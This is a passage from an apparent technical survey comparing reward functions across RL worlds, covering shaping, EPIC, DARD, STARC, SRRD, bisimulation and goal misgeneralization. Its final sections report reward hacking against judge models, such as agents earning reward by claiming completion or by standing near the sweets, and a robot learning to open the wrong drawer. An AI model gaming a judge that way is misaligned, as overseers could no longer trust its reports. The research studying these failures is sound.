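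| R to M | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| R to R | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

B sets the opposite task from A, while E sets the same task as A, but their straight-line distances from A are almost equal, at 2.00 for B and 1.92 for E. If E's shaping term were ten times as large, its distance would be 19.2.

The distance also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all of A's rewards by 10 moves the world 12.7 away from the original, although it gives no agent a reason to act differently. Dividing the rewards in both A and B by 100 brings the two opposite tasks within 0.02 of each other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that, in general, the distance can be arbitrarily large between rewards that rank all policies the same way and arbitrarily small between rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

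### Changes that preserve the task

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c multiplies every policy's total by c, so the order of the policies stays the same.

Potential shaping, which produced world E, adds a term that depends on a value Φ attached to each state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell made this result well known in 1999, though the course notes *Reward Shaping* trace it back to earlier work. A short proof adds up the extra terms over an episode:

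(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The Φ values of the states between the first and last cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once at the same discount. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term approaches zero as the episode continues. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence.

Other kinds of hint don't have this property. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 at the goal. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point in total, so without discounting the agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Researchers in 1998 saw something similar in a bicycle simulation, where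 the agent rode in circles around its starting point. Potential shaping would also subtract 3 for each step back, so the round trip would lose 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

Shaping can make a reward function unrecognizable. Klassen notes that the best possible total from each state is a particularly helpful choice of Φ. In corridor A, these totals are 9 for L and 10 for both M and R. With them as Φ, the correct key always earns 0 and the wrong key earns −0.9, −1.9 or −1, depending on the cell. An agent in this version never receives a positive reward, but it has the same task as in A.

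The proof needs more care when episodes are short, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then depends on where the agent ends up. If corridor B has a shaping term ten times as large as E's and the episode stops after two steps, walking left earns −8.1 and walking right earns 6.2, so the shaping has reversed the task. Setting Φ to 0 at the end of every episode, wherever the agent is, removes the problem. Generated worlds stay consistent only for minutes, so it is worth checking for this problem before assuming a shaping term is harmless.

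The last change moves reward among the possible next states without changing its average. Suppose the floor of corridor A is slippery, so pressing "right" in M takes the agent to R 80% of the time and leaves it in M otherwise. A reward of 1 for arriving in R averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 4 for slipping and 0 for arriving. The agent can't choose whether it slips, so every policy has the same expected total under both. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. Unlike scaling and shaping, it depends on the dynamics. If the floor were dry, the agent would never slip, and the second version would give no reward.

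Two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given world if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other, according to a theorem that Skalse and colleagues use.

### The best policy and the whole ranking

Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank other policies differently. Suppose a variant of A also gives a reward of 0.6 for each step that ends in L. Always pressing "right" still earns 10 and is still best. An agent that alternates between R and M earns 5.26 under both reward functions. But an agent that always presses "left" earns 0 under A and 6 under the variant, so the variant reverses the ranking of these two agents.

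*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies in a given task. This set is larger than the set of changes that preserve the whole ranking of policies. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) therefore uses different distances between reward functions for different purposes. One is zero whenever the two functions have the same best policies. Another compares how they rank policies and ignores rewards for anything that no policy can reach.

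Agreement on the best policy is enough to predict only what perfectly trained agents do, and real agents often fall short of that. An agent in the variant of A may discover L first and settle there, which it has no reason to do in A. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to care about the whole ranking. If a person prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3, but the agent's reward ranks 3 above 2, the mistake doesn't show as long as the agent can reach outcome 1. If a later version of the world blocks outcome 1, the agent pursues outcome 3, which the person likes least.

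### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues propose EPIC, a distance between reward functions. It first converts each function into a canonical form, a standard version with any shaping removed, and then measures how well the two canonical forms correlate.

Write R̄(s) for the average reward of moving from s to a random state with a random action, and R̄ for the average of this over all s. The canonical form is

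C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γR̄(s′) − R̄(s) − γR̄.

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, but both terms cancel. The addition changes R̄(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), where Φ̄ is the average of Φ over states. Subtracting R̄(s) therefore cancels the −Φ(s), and adding γR̄(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′). The remaining constants, γ²Φ̄ − γΦ̄ − γ(γΦ̄ − Φ̄), sum to 0.

In the corridors, let the cell, the key and the next cell be uniform and independent, so that all 18 combinations count equally. In A, a random move earns 1/3 on average from any cell, and the canonical reward for moving from M to R is

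1 + 0.9 × 1/3 − 1/3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 2/3.

In E, the averages are 1.23 from L, 0.23 from M and −0.77 from R, with an overall average of 0.23. The same move comes to

1.8 + 0.9 × (−0.77) − 0.23 − 0.9 × 0.23 = 2/3,

apart from rounding. The other moves agree too. In both worlds the canonical reward is 2/3 for any move that ends in R and −1/3 for any other. In B it is 2/3 for a move that ends in L and −1/3 for any other.

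The second stage uses the Pearson distance,

d = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the canonical rewards. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect it. A and E have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. For A and B, the average product of the canonical rewards is −1/9 and each has a variance of 2/9, so the correlation is −1/2 and the distance is √0.75, or about 0.866. The correlation isn't −1 because both rewards treat moves that end in M alike.

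Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which here means the reward lost by training on one reward function and being scored by the other. The loss is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × d / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ measures the size of the scoring reward, and K measures how much more often the best policies make some move than the comparison sampled it. This guarantee is very loose. In corridor A, K is 18 and ‖R‖ is 0.58, so it limits the loss to about 1,660 × d. No policy can lose more than 10 there, so the limit is useful only when d is below about 0.006.

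The measured distances are more useful than the bound. Gleave and colleagues used a maze where a point must get around a wall. They compared the true reward with several learned versions, then trained agents on each. The table gives EPIC distances computed from random movement and from a mixture of random and expert movement. In the last column, a return closer to zero is better.

| Reward function | Distance, random movement | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
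|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Small distances from the true reward corresponded to good returns, even when the team moved the wall and trained new agents. The exception was Mirage, a reward function the team designed to defeat the method. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the measured distance is tiny, but an agent trained on Mirage goes straight there. Choosing which moves to compare the rewards on is therefore the same problem as choosing a probe policy.

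Gleave and colleagues also tried correlating the total rewards of whole episodes, which needs no canonical form. On a task where a point moves along a line, the distance between a sparse reward and its shaped copy was 0.56 by this method and less than 0.001 by EPIC. The first distance was larger because shaping shifts each total by the value it assigns to the starting state, which varied in this task.

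### Impossible moves and swapped controls

EPIC's canonical form averages over moves to random states, including moves that can't happen. In the corridors, an agent can't jump from L to R in one step. Adding 10 to A's reward for that jump therefore leaves every policy's return unchanged, but the EPIC distance between the two versions is 0.52. Correlating only the possible moves doesn't help, because the averages inside the canonical form still include the jump.

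Gleave and colleagues deliberately count reward differences on impossible moves, since a move that is impossible in one world may be possible in another. One of their examples compares two reward functions for a small grid, one of which heavily penalizes the squares beside the path. If the agent always goes where it intends, both rewards favor the same route. If it sometimes slips, the reward with the heavy penalty favors a detour. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27, which is useful to know for anyone who plans to use these rewards where the agent can slip. But when comparing two existing worlds with known dynamics, differences that no agent can encounter only add noise.

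EPIC also assigns A and D a distance of 0, because both give a reward of 1 for ending a step in R. That suits a catalogue of goals, but EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so its distance can't reflect the swapped controls.

### DARD

The impossible moves are a bigger problem when the reward function is a trained network. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A network trained on real movements has no examples to learn from here, so it may give teleporting any reward, and EPIC would include that reward in its averages.

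Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the dynamics to stay close to moves that can happen. Let R_T(s) be the average reward of the moves that random actions really produce from s. DARD computes

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γR_T(s′) − R_T(s) − γE[R(S′, A, S″)],

where A is a random action, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. It then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does. Shaping cancels for the same reason as before. For A and B, using the six possible moves, the correlation is again −1/2 and the distance 0.866.

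Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two tasks: steering a ball to a goal among other moving balls, and Reacher, the jointed arm that has to touch a target. They wrote one reward function by hand and trained the others. The handwritten one equals a shaped copy of the true reward for possible moves and is random for impossible ones. The table gives distances from the true reward, computed from random movement.

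| Task and reward function | DARD | EPIC | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls: random for impossible moves | 0.00 | 0.64 | 12.2 |
| Balls: learned from reward labels | 0.03 | 0.69 | 12.0 |
| Balls: learned from preferences | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: random for impossible moves | 0.00 | 0.53 | 83.4 |
| Reacher: learned from reward labels | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Reacher: learned from preferences | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

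EPIC rated reward functions that trained good agents as very far from the true reward, and in Reacher it ranked the two learned ones in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly. Training the label-based network on random pairs of states as well, the kind EPIC samples, cut its EPIC distance on the ball task from 0.69 to 0.01, which confirms that the large distance came from testing the network on pairs unlike its training data. But DARD's distances in Reacher barely reflect how much worse the preference-based reward was. Its distance was 0.06, against 0.05 for the label-based reward, while its return was 33, against 82.

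DARD has a weakness that could matter a great deal for generated worlds. It compares each move with its neighbors, so small errors in the reward function dominate the result when all the neighbors earn nearly the same reward. In the maze from Gleave and colleagues' experiment, the distance between a reasonably good learned reward and the true one was 0.20 under DARD and 0.01 under EPIC. Making each time step five times as long reduced the DARD distance to 0.02. Little changes from one frame to the next at Genie 3's frame rate, so using DARD there would probably require treating about a second of play as a single step.

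The dynamics model can also hide differences between reward functions. Wulfe and colleagues imagine a driving model that never predicts a crash because crashes are rare in its data. Two reward functions that differ only in their penalty for crashes may then look identical, unless the sampled moves include crashes.

DARD does not fully exclude impossible moves either. The last term in its formula pairs a state that can follow s with one that can follow s′, and the agent may have no way to get from one to the other. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such pairs are at least close to real moves. In the corridors, this term includes the impossible jump from L to R. With the bonus of 10 for that jump, the DARD distance between the two versions of A is 0.73, even larger than the EPIC distance. With a bonus of 1, the distances are 0.13 for DARD and 0.21 for EPIC.

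### STARC

STARC is a family of distances that remove all three harmless changes. Each member works in three steps:

1. Canonicalize. Replace each reward R by c(R), which is the same for any two rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Normalize. Divide c(R) by its size, so that scaling no longer matters. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the results, for example the straight-line one.

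The simplest canonical form Skalse and colleagues give is called value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. Pick any fixed policy, such as pressing random keys, and let V(s) be its expected discounted reward from state s. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ],

where S′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in s. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, along with any reward for impossible moves. Shaping changes V(s) by −Φ(s), which cancels the shaping term. If the fixed policy presses random keys, c(R) has a simple meaning: how much better it is to press this key once and act randomly afterwards than to act randomly from the start.

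In corridor A, a random agent's expected return is 2.82 from L, 3.45 from M and 3.73 from R. Pressing "right" in M is therefore worth 1 − 3.45 + 0.9 × 3.73 = 0.91. The table gives the value of pressing "right" in each cell, and the value of pressing "left" is its negative.

| World | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| B | −0.63 | −0.91 | −0.28 |

After normalization, A and B are 1.95 apart, out of a maximum of 2. They are not exact opposites because an agent that steps back and forth between M and L earns nothing in A, the same as one that stays in L, but in B it earns about half as much as the one that stays.

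The next table lists distances from A. The STARC column uses VAL and halves the straight-line distance so it runs from 0 to 1 like the others. Subtraction and DARD use the six possible moves.

| Change to A's reward | Subtraction | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite task (B) | 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Shaping (E) | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping ten times as large | 19.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
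| All rewards multiplied by 10 | 12.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 10 for the impossible jump | 0 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0 |

### What the bounds guarantee

Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected total under two reward functions. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that the second reward function ranks at least as high. The switch may still lose reward under the first function. For every STARC distance d, Skalse and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss,

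J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ K × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where max J₁ and min J₁ are the totals of the best and worst policies, and K is a constant for the world in question. If d is small, no amount of training on the second reward can do much harm by the standards of the first. This covers agents that stop halfway as well as perfectly trained ones.

They also prove a lower bound. For any two reward functions, there is at least one such switch with

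J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ k × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where k is another positive constant. A large distance therefore always reflects a real conflict between the two rewards. It also follows that d is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies alike.

EPIC has no upper bound of this form. Gleave and colleagues' bound compares the loss with the size of the reward function, which can be enormous even when the rewards an agent can earn are small. If we add a bonus of 100 for the impossible jump in both A and B, the tasks are still opposite, and an agent that follows the wrong one still loses as much reward as possible. But the shared bonus now dominates both canonical forms, and the EPIC distance falls from 0.87 to 0.015. A larger bonus would bring the distance arbitrarily close to 0.

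A lower bound fails for the opposite reason, since the bonus of 10 in A adds distance without changing any policy's total reward. Skalse and colleagues give a second example that works under any dynamics. Two reward functions give reward for only one action in one state, and they give different amounts depending on where that action leads. Both rank policies by how often they take the action, yet EPIC assigns the two functions a nonzero distance.

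DARD does no better. Skalse and colleagues note that nobody has proved an upper bound for it. They also show that the lower bound fails in a world where actions have no effect and two rewards differ only for impossible moves. The upper bound can fail too, as in the corridors, where the DARD distance between A and B drops to 0.02 when both include the bonus of 100.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve on it much. I read this as applying only to rankings within one world. The constants K and k depend on the states, dynamics and discount factor, so a distance of 0.1 may be harmless in one world and serious in another.

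### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested how closely each distance correlated with regret in small random worlds, each with 32 states and 4 actions. For 49,152 pairs of reward functions, they found the best policy for each reward and measured how much it lost under the other, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Plain subtraction, with no canonical form or normalization, had a correlation of only 0.30 with this loss.

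The table covers the versions that normalize. The first column of numbers uses the straight-line distance throughout, as the original EPIC and DARD do. The other two give the best and worst results among the size and distance measures tested.

| Canonical form | Straight-line | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.63 | −0.05 |
| EPIC | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| DARD | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
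| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| VAL | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

VAL is clearly ahead in the straight-line comparison, but much of its lead disappears when every method uses its best settings. Those settings weight each move by its probability, which removes impossible moves, as VAL does by itself. The best result came from a version that doesn't remove redistribution and so isn't a STARC distance. VAL's main advantage is that it is hard to misuse. Its worst result is 0.71, while a poor choice of settings ruins the results of every other method. The spread from 0.71 to 0.87 also shows that distances that are "equal up to constant factors" can still differ in practice.

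These worlds were small enough to compute everything exactly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact EPIC requires every transition, and in larger worlds one has to estimate it from samples, which adds errors.

### Using each world's own dynamics

DARD and STARC account for the dynamics, but they apply the same dynamics to both reward functions. They therefore put A and D at distance 0, as EPIC does, whichever corridor's dynamics they use.

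One way to detect the swapped controls is to compute each world's VAL values with its own dynamics and compare them key by key. In D, pressing "right" is worth −0.28 in L, −0.91 in M and −0.63 in R, exactly the reverse of A. On the scale from 0 to 1, the distance between A and D is now 1, while B and D are only 0.21 apart because "left" is the key to press in both. C stays at distance 0 from A, provided someone has matched the desert cells to the forest ones.

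Skalse and colleagues' bounds don't cover this comparison, since they assume a single world.

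## Comparing rewards that are hidden or given by a judge model

Computing EPIC, DARD or STARC requires the reward for every relevant move, and DARD and STARC also require the dynamics. A world written as a program supplies both, but a world like Genie 3's supplies only frames. Its rollouts cover a small part of what could happen, its states have no names in common with another world's, and its rewards may be missing or come from a judge model that makes mistakes.

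### Rewards for only some of the moves

EPIC removes shaping by subtracting the average reward for moving from a state to random other states. Rollouts contain few of those moves. The usual estimate adds up only the rewards found in the rollouts but divides by the number of moves in the full average, so its averages are too small and the shaping no longer cancels. In the corridors, an agent can produce only 6 of the 18 combinations of cell, key and next cell. Estimated from those six, the EPIC distance between A and E is 0.30, although they set the same task and their true distance is 0. With no correction for shaping, the distance would be 0.37.

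*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* measures this effect in a world with eight states, where every canonical reward should be 0. With a third of the moves missing, EPIC's estimates for one move had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with about three quarters missing it was 7.36. The paper's alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), takes most of its averages over moves that follow one another in the rollouts:

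C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) ].

A is a random action. S₁ stands for states that follow s′, and S₂ for states that follow s. S₃ covers every state in the sample from which the agent moved, and S₄ covers the states that came next. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The first three averages resemble DARD's, except that the third covers the whole sample instead of the neighborhood of one move. These three would not remove all the shaping, so the other four averages cancel the rest. For example, shaping adds γ²Φ(S₁) through the first average and subtracts it through the fourth.

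Only the last two averages pair states that may not follow one another, and even those averages include some recorded moves. The paper proves that the leftover shaping, relative to the largest possible canonical reward, is at most M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. M is the largest value that the shaping gives any state, and Z is the largest unshaped reward. The proof assumes that the rollouts contain nearly all possible moves between states, which is unlikely with only a few rollouts.

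The main test checked whether SRRD would give a distance near 0 between a reward function and its shaped copy when the two were sampled separately, on a 20 × 20 grid and in a game with moving obstacles. SRRD's distances fell towards 0 with fewer rollouts than EPIC's or DARD's. When agents could move only to neighboring cells, the samples covered less than 10% of all combinations regardless of the number of rollouts, and EPIC performed barely better than using no correction.

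A second test used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, based on its nearest neighbors. It covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. Average accuracy across all 28 was 67% with no correction, 70% with EPIC or DARD, and 74% with SRRD.

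In the main test, SRRD compared the two rewards only on moves that occurred in both samples. This works on a grid, where many rollouts pass through the same cells. In a generated world, two visits to the same place rarely produce identical frames, so the samples may share no moves.

### Measures for whole worlds

Researchers in transfer learning, which reuses what an agent learned in one task to speed up learning in another, have long needed ways to measure the distance between worlds with different states. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides these distances into two families. Performance-based measures, which form one family, compare the policies of trained agents or test how much training in one world helps in the other. The size of that benefit may be the best measure of all, but it is usually known only after training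 in the second world.

Model-based measures compare the worlds themselves. Some use only the rewards or only the dynamics. Compliance, which uses both, is the average probability that a step recorded in one world would have occurred in the other with the same reward. If we record all six possible moves in corridor B, only two, from L to M and from R to M, earn the same reward in A. The compliance is therefore 1/3, and the distance is 2/3. For E, the compliance is 1/6 because shaping changes five of the six rewards, so E appears farther from A than B does.

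Compliance still requires someone to specify which cells in the two worlds correspond, while bisimulation finds the correspondence without that input. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines two states as bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to bisimilar states.

This is too strict for most purposes, since a difference of 0.001 in one probability breaks the match. Ferns (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance. For a state s in one world and a state t in another, a common form is

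d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + γ W(P₁(s, a), P₂(t, a)) ].

W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions over next states, with d as the distance between states. One can compute d by starting with d = 0 for every pair and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

In the corridors, the next cell is certain, so W is the distance between the two next cells. At the left ends of A and B, pressing "left" earns 0 in A and 1 in B, and the agent stays where it is in both. The distance between these two cells is therefore at least 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the largest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The starting cells are also 10 apart, because pressing "left" in M earns 0 in A and 1 in B and then leads to those left ends.

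| World | Distance from A by compliance | Distance from A by bisimulation, starting cells |
|---|---|---|
| B (opposite reward) | 0.67 | 10 |
| C (desert) | 0, if someone matches the cells | 0 |
| D (controls swapped) | 1 | 10 |
| E (shaping term) | 0.83 | 9.5 |

Bisimulation doesn't use the frames, so the desert doesn't affect it. But reward shaping makes E nearly as far from A as B is. Replacing the rewards with canonical ones first, such as STARC's, would reduce E's distance from A to 0.

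Like PATA-EC, bisimulation puts B and D at distance 0, because pressing "left" leads to the reward in both. It compares only keys and rewards, so D's right end matches B's left end. A related method, homomorphism, can match actions as well as states, which is necessary when two worlds have different controls. In the corridors, this allows too many matches. Swapping the keys turns D into A, as it should for someone cataloguing goals, but swapping the keys and reversing the order of the cells also turns B into A, even though their tasks are opposite.

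A distance between worlds has to combine the distances between their states. Averaging over all pairs of cells would put world A at a distance of 3.4 from itself, because its own cells differ from one another. Visús and colleagues describe better choices, such as the Hausdorff distance, which matches every state to the closest state in the other world and takes the largest of these distances.

Until recently, little had been proved about bisimulation between separate worlds. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that the distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality across worlds, so if one world is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first can't be far from the third, a property clustering needs. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You,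 2025) uses these properties to bound how much reward an agent can lose when it takes its policy from one world to another.

### Matching states from pixels

These methods need a table of states and a lot of computation. Two worlds with 1,000 states each have a million pairs of states, and the formula needs a Wasserstein distance for each pair and action. Comparing ten thousand worlds with each other means repeating this for about 50 million pairs of worlds. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) reduces the computation for worlds without randomness. One of its algorithms estimates the distance from sampled moves, and another trains a network to predict it, which also works when states are continuous. The paper also defines a version of the distance for a single policy, which doesn't require comparing every action.

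A network of this kind could take frames as input, but it would need memory of the episode to track things the current frame doesn't show, such as a key the agent has picked up.

The matching also depends on the rewards. If no rollout finds the lollipop, every recorded reward is 0 and the formula gives 0 for every pair of states, so all unsolved worlds look identical. The same happens if nobody recorded the rewards.

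### Why behavior does not determine the reward

When the rewards are missing, one can try to infer them from what a trained agent does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much this can reveal, given unlimited data. Even complete knowledge of the best policies leaves a huge range of possible rewards. Pick any number Ψ(s) for each state. A reward function fits if, in every state,

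E[ R(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′) ] = Ψ(s) for the best actions, and less than Ψ(s) for all others.

In corridor A, the best policy always presses "right". With Ψ = 0 everywhere, a reward of 0 for "right" and any penalty for "left" would produce the same policy. The penalty could be 0.01 in one cell and 1,000 in another.

Recorded episodes give even less information about the rewards. An agent that has mastered A starts in M, goes to R and never visits L. L could therefore give a reward of 1,000 per step, as long as the penalty for stepping into L is large enough to cancel it.

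An agent's mistakes give information about its reward, because it makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Suppose the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × A(s, a)), where A(s, a) is how much worse the action is than the best one, written as a negative number. With β = 1, such an agent presses "left" in M 13% of the time in corridor A. In the variant of corridor A that also gives a reward of 0.6 for each step ending in L, and has the same best policy, it presses "left" in M 21% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of behavior determines the reward up to shaping, redistribution and moves the agent can't reach. But the result requires the agent's mistakes to follow the assumed formula exactly, and there is no reason to expect this of a large neural network.

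The total reward of each episode reveals much more about the reward function. The totals for every possible episode determine the function except for rewards on unreachable moves and shaping that gives the starting state a value of 0. Scores are therefore worth recording even when nobody can read the reward function.

An inferred reward may also be useless in another world. Every key in A leads to a different cell than it does in D, so a record of A contains none of the moves that occur in D. From that record, one can infer what "right" earns in M when it leads to R, but not what it would earn if it led to L. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when two worlds have different dynamics, a reward inferred from behavior in the first can take any value in the second. To use the reward in the second world, one has to add an assumption, such as that the reward depends only on the cell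 where the agent ends up.

### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on this ambiguity used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on levels that differed in layout but always had the coin at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

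In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so training did not favor the first over the second. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and reports that the agent got the coin in 59% of the changed levels. Even an agent that could not see the coin would have run into it 56% of the time.

Suppose one generated world rewards reaching the coin, another rewards reaching the right-hand wall, and the coin always lies next to the wall. No rollout can distinguish the two worlds, so they train an agent identically. They differ only when the coin is placed elsewhere. A few such cases are enough to change what an agent learns. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to change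 what the agent learned.

The training method also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training, which maximizes the average reward over all levels, with training on the levels where regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, is largest. Regret-based training picks out a rare level in which the coin is elsewhere, even though that level has little effect on the average. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy that is best according to the theory.

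A collection of generated worlds can make a task clear even if it is ambiguous in each world alone. If every candy store has its lollipop on the counter, agents may learn to go to the counter rather than to the lollipop. Measuring the distance between individual worlds won't reveal this, but moving the lollipop will.

### What a judge model rewards

SIMA 2's reward came from a judge model, and many robotics projects use one too. *RoboJev* (2026), a judge for robot videos, is a typical design. It takes the instruction, ten frames spread evenly over the attempt and the last image from any other cameras. It then converts the scores that a vision-language model gives to the answers "true" and "false" into a probability of success. An agent trained on this probability learns to produce videos that score well, whether or not the task is done.

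Not every error changes the task. Suppose a judge accepts successes with probability t and failures with probability f, whatever the failure looks like. A policy that succeeds with probability p then earns

f + (t − f) × p

on average. As long as t is larger than f, this ranks all policies correctly. A judge that accepted 60% of failures at random would slow training down, but it would set the right task.

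A judge model's errors cause trouble when they depend on how the agent fails. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of attempts in which an agent takes the lollipop, 5% of those in which it wanders, and 80% of those in which it only stands by the sweets. An agent that takes the lollipop half the time and otherwise wanders gets an average reward of 0.475. One that always stands by the sweets gets 0.8, even though it never follows the instruction to find the lollipop.

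### How often judges err

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models judge whether a robot succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on whether two parts really touch. The models did much better when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. One model's reasoning suggested that it tends to treat unclear evidence as success.

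Judges of computer-use agents, which click and type in ordinary software, also err mostly by accepting failures. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of 27 models with human verdicts on 1,019 attempts. Over all models, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard cases, most of which had divided the human annotators, it was right 69.7% of the time, no better than always answering "failure" on that set. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the choice of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. The judges relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screen, so an agent could earn reward by declaring that it had finished.

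Some results are more favorable. *WorldGym* (2025) used GPT-4o to score attempts inside a world model, after testing it on real and simulated robot videos, where GPT-4o rarely marked a failed attempt as a success. Navasardyan and colleagues put GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the real videos at 0.89, but measured only 0.69 across their own sources. A judge's accuracy in one set of worlds is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

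The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collects further measurements. One judge accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. In another test, rewording the instruction changed GPT-5.1's verdict on whether the same robot video showed a success or a failure in 15% of cases when only the vocabulary changed, and in 30% when the perspective changed. Two generated worlds whose instructions are paraphrases of each other could therefore reward different behavior.

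Changing the judge's settings also changes what the agent is rewarded for. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge labeled too many failed attempts as successes when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting an attempt as successful only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 removed many of these false successes. Stricter thresholds usually reject some real successes too, and if those share a feature, such as a poor camera angle, the agent learns to avoid it.

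### How training amplifies an error

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates success from eight frames. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's measurement of how far the drawer had opened. The last column shows how often the trained robots opened the wrong drawer in the real world. The untrained robot did so in 8.3% of trials.

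| Source of the reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong drawer (points) | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 | 10.0% |
| Robometer with edited frames | +14.1 | +1.9 | 10.8% |

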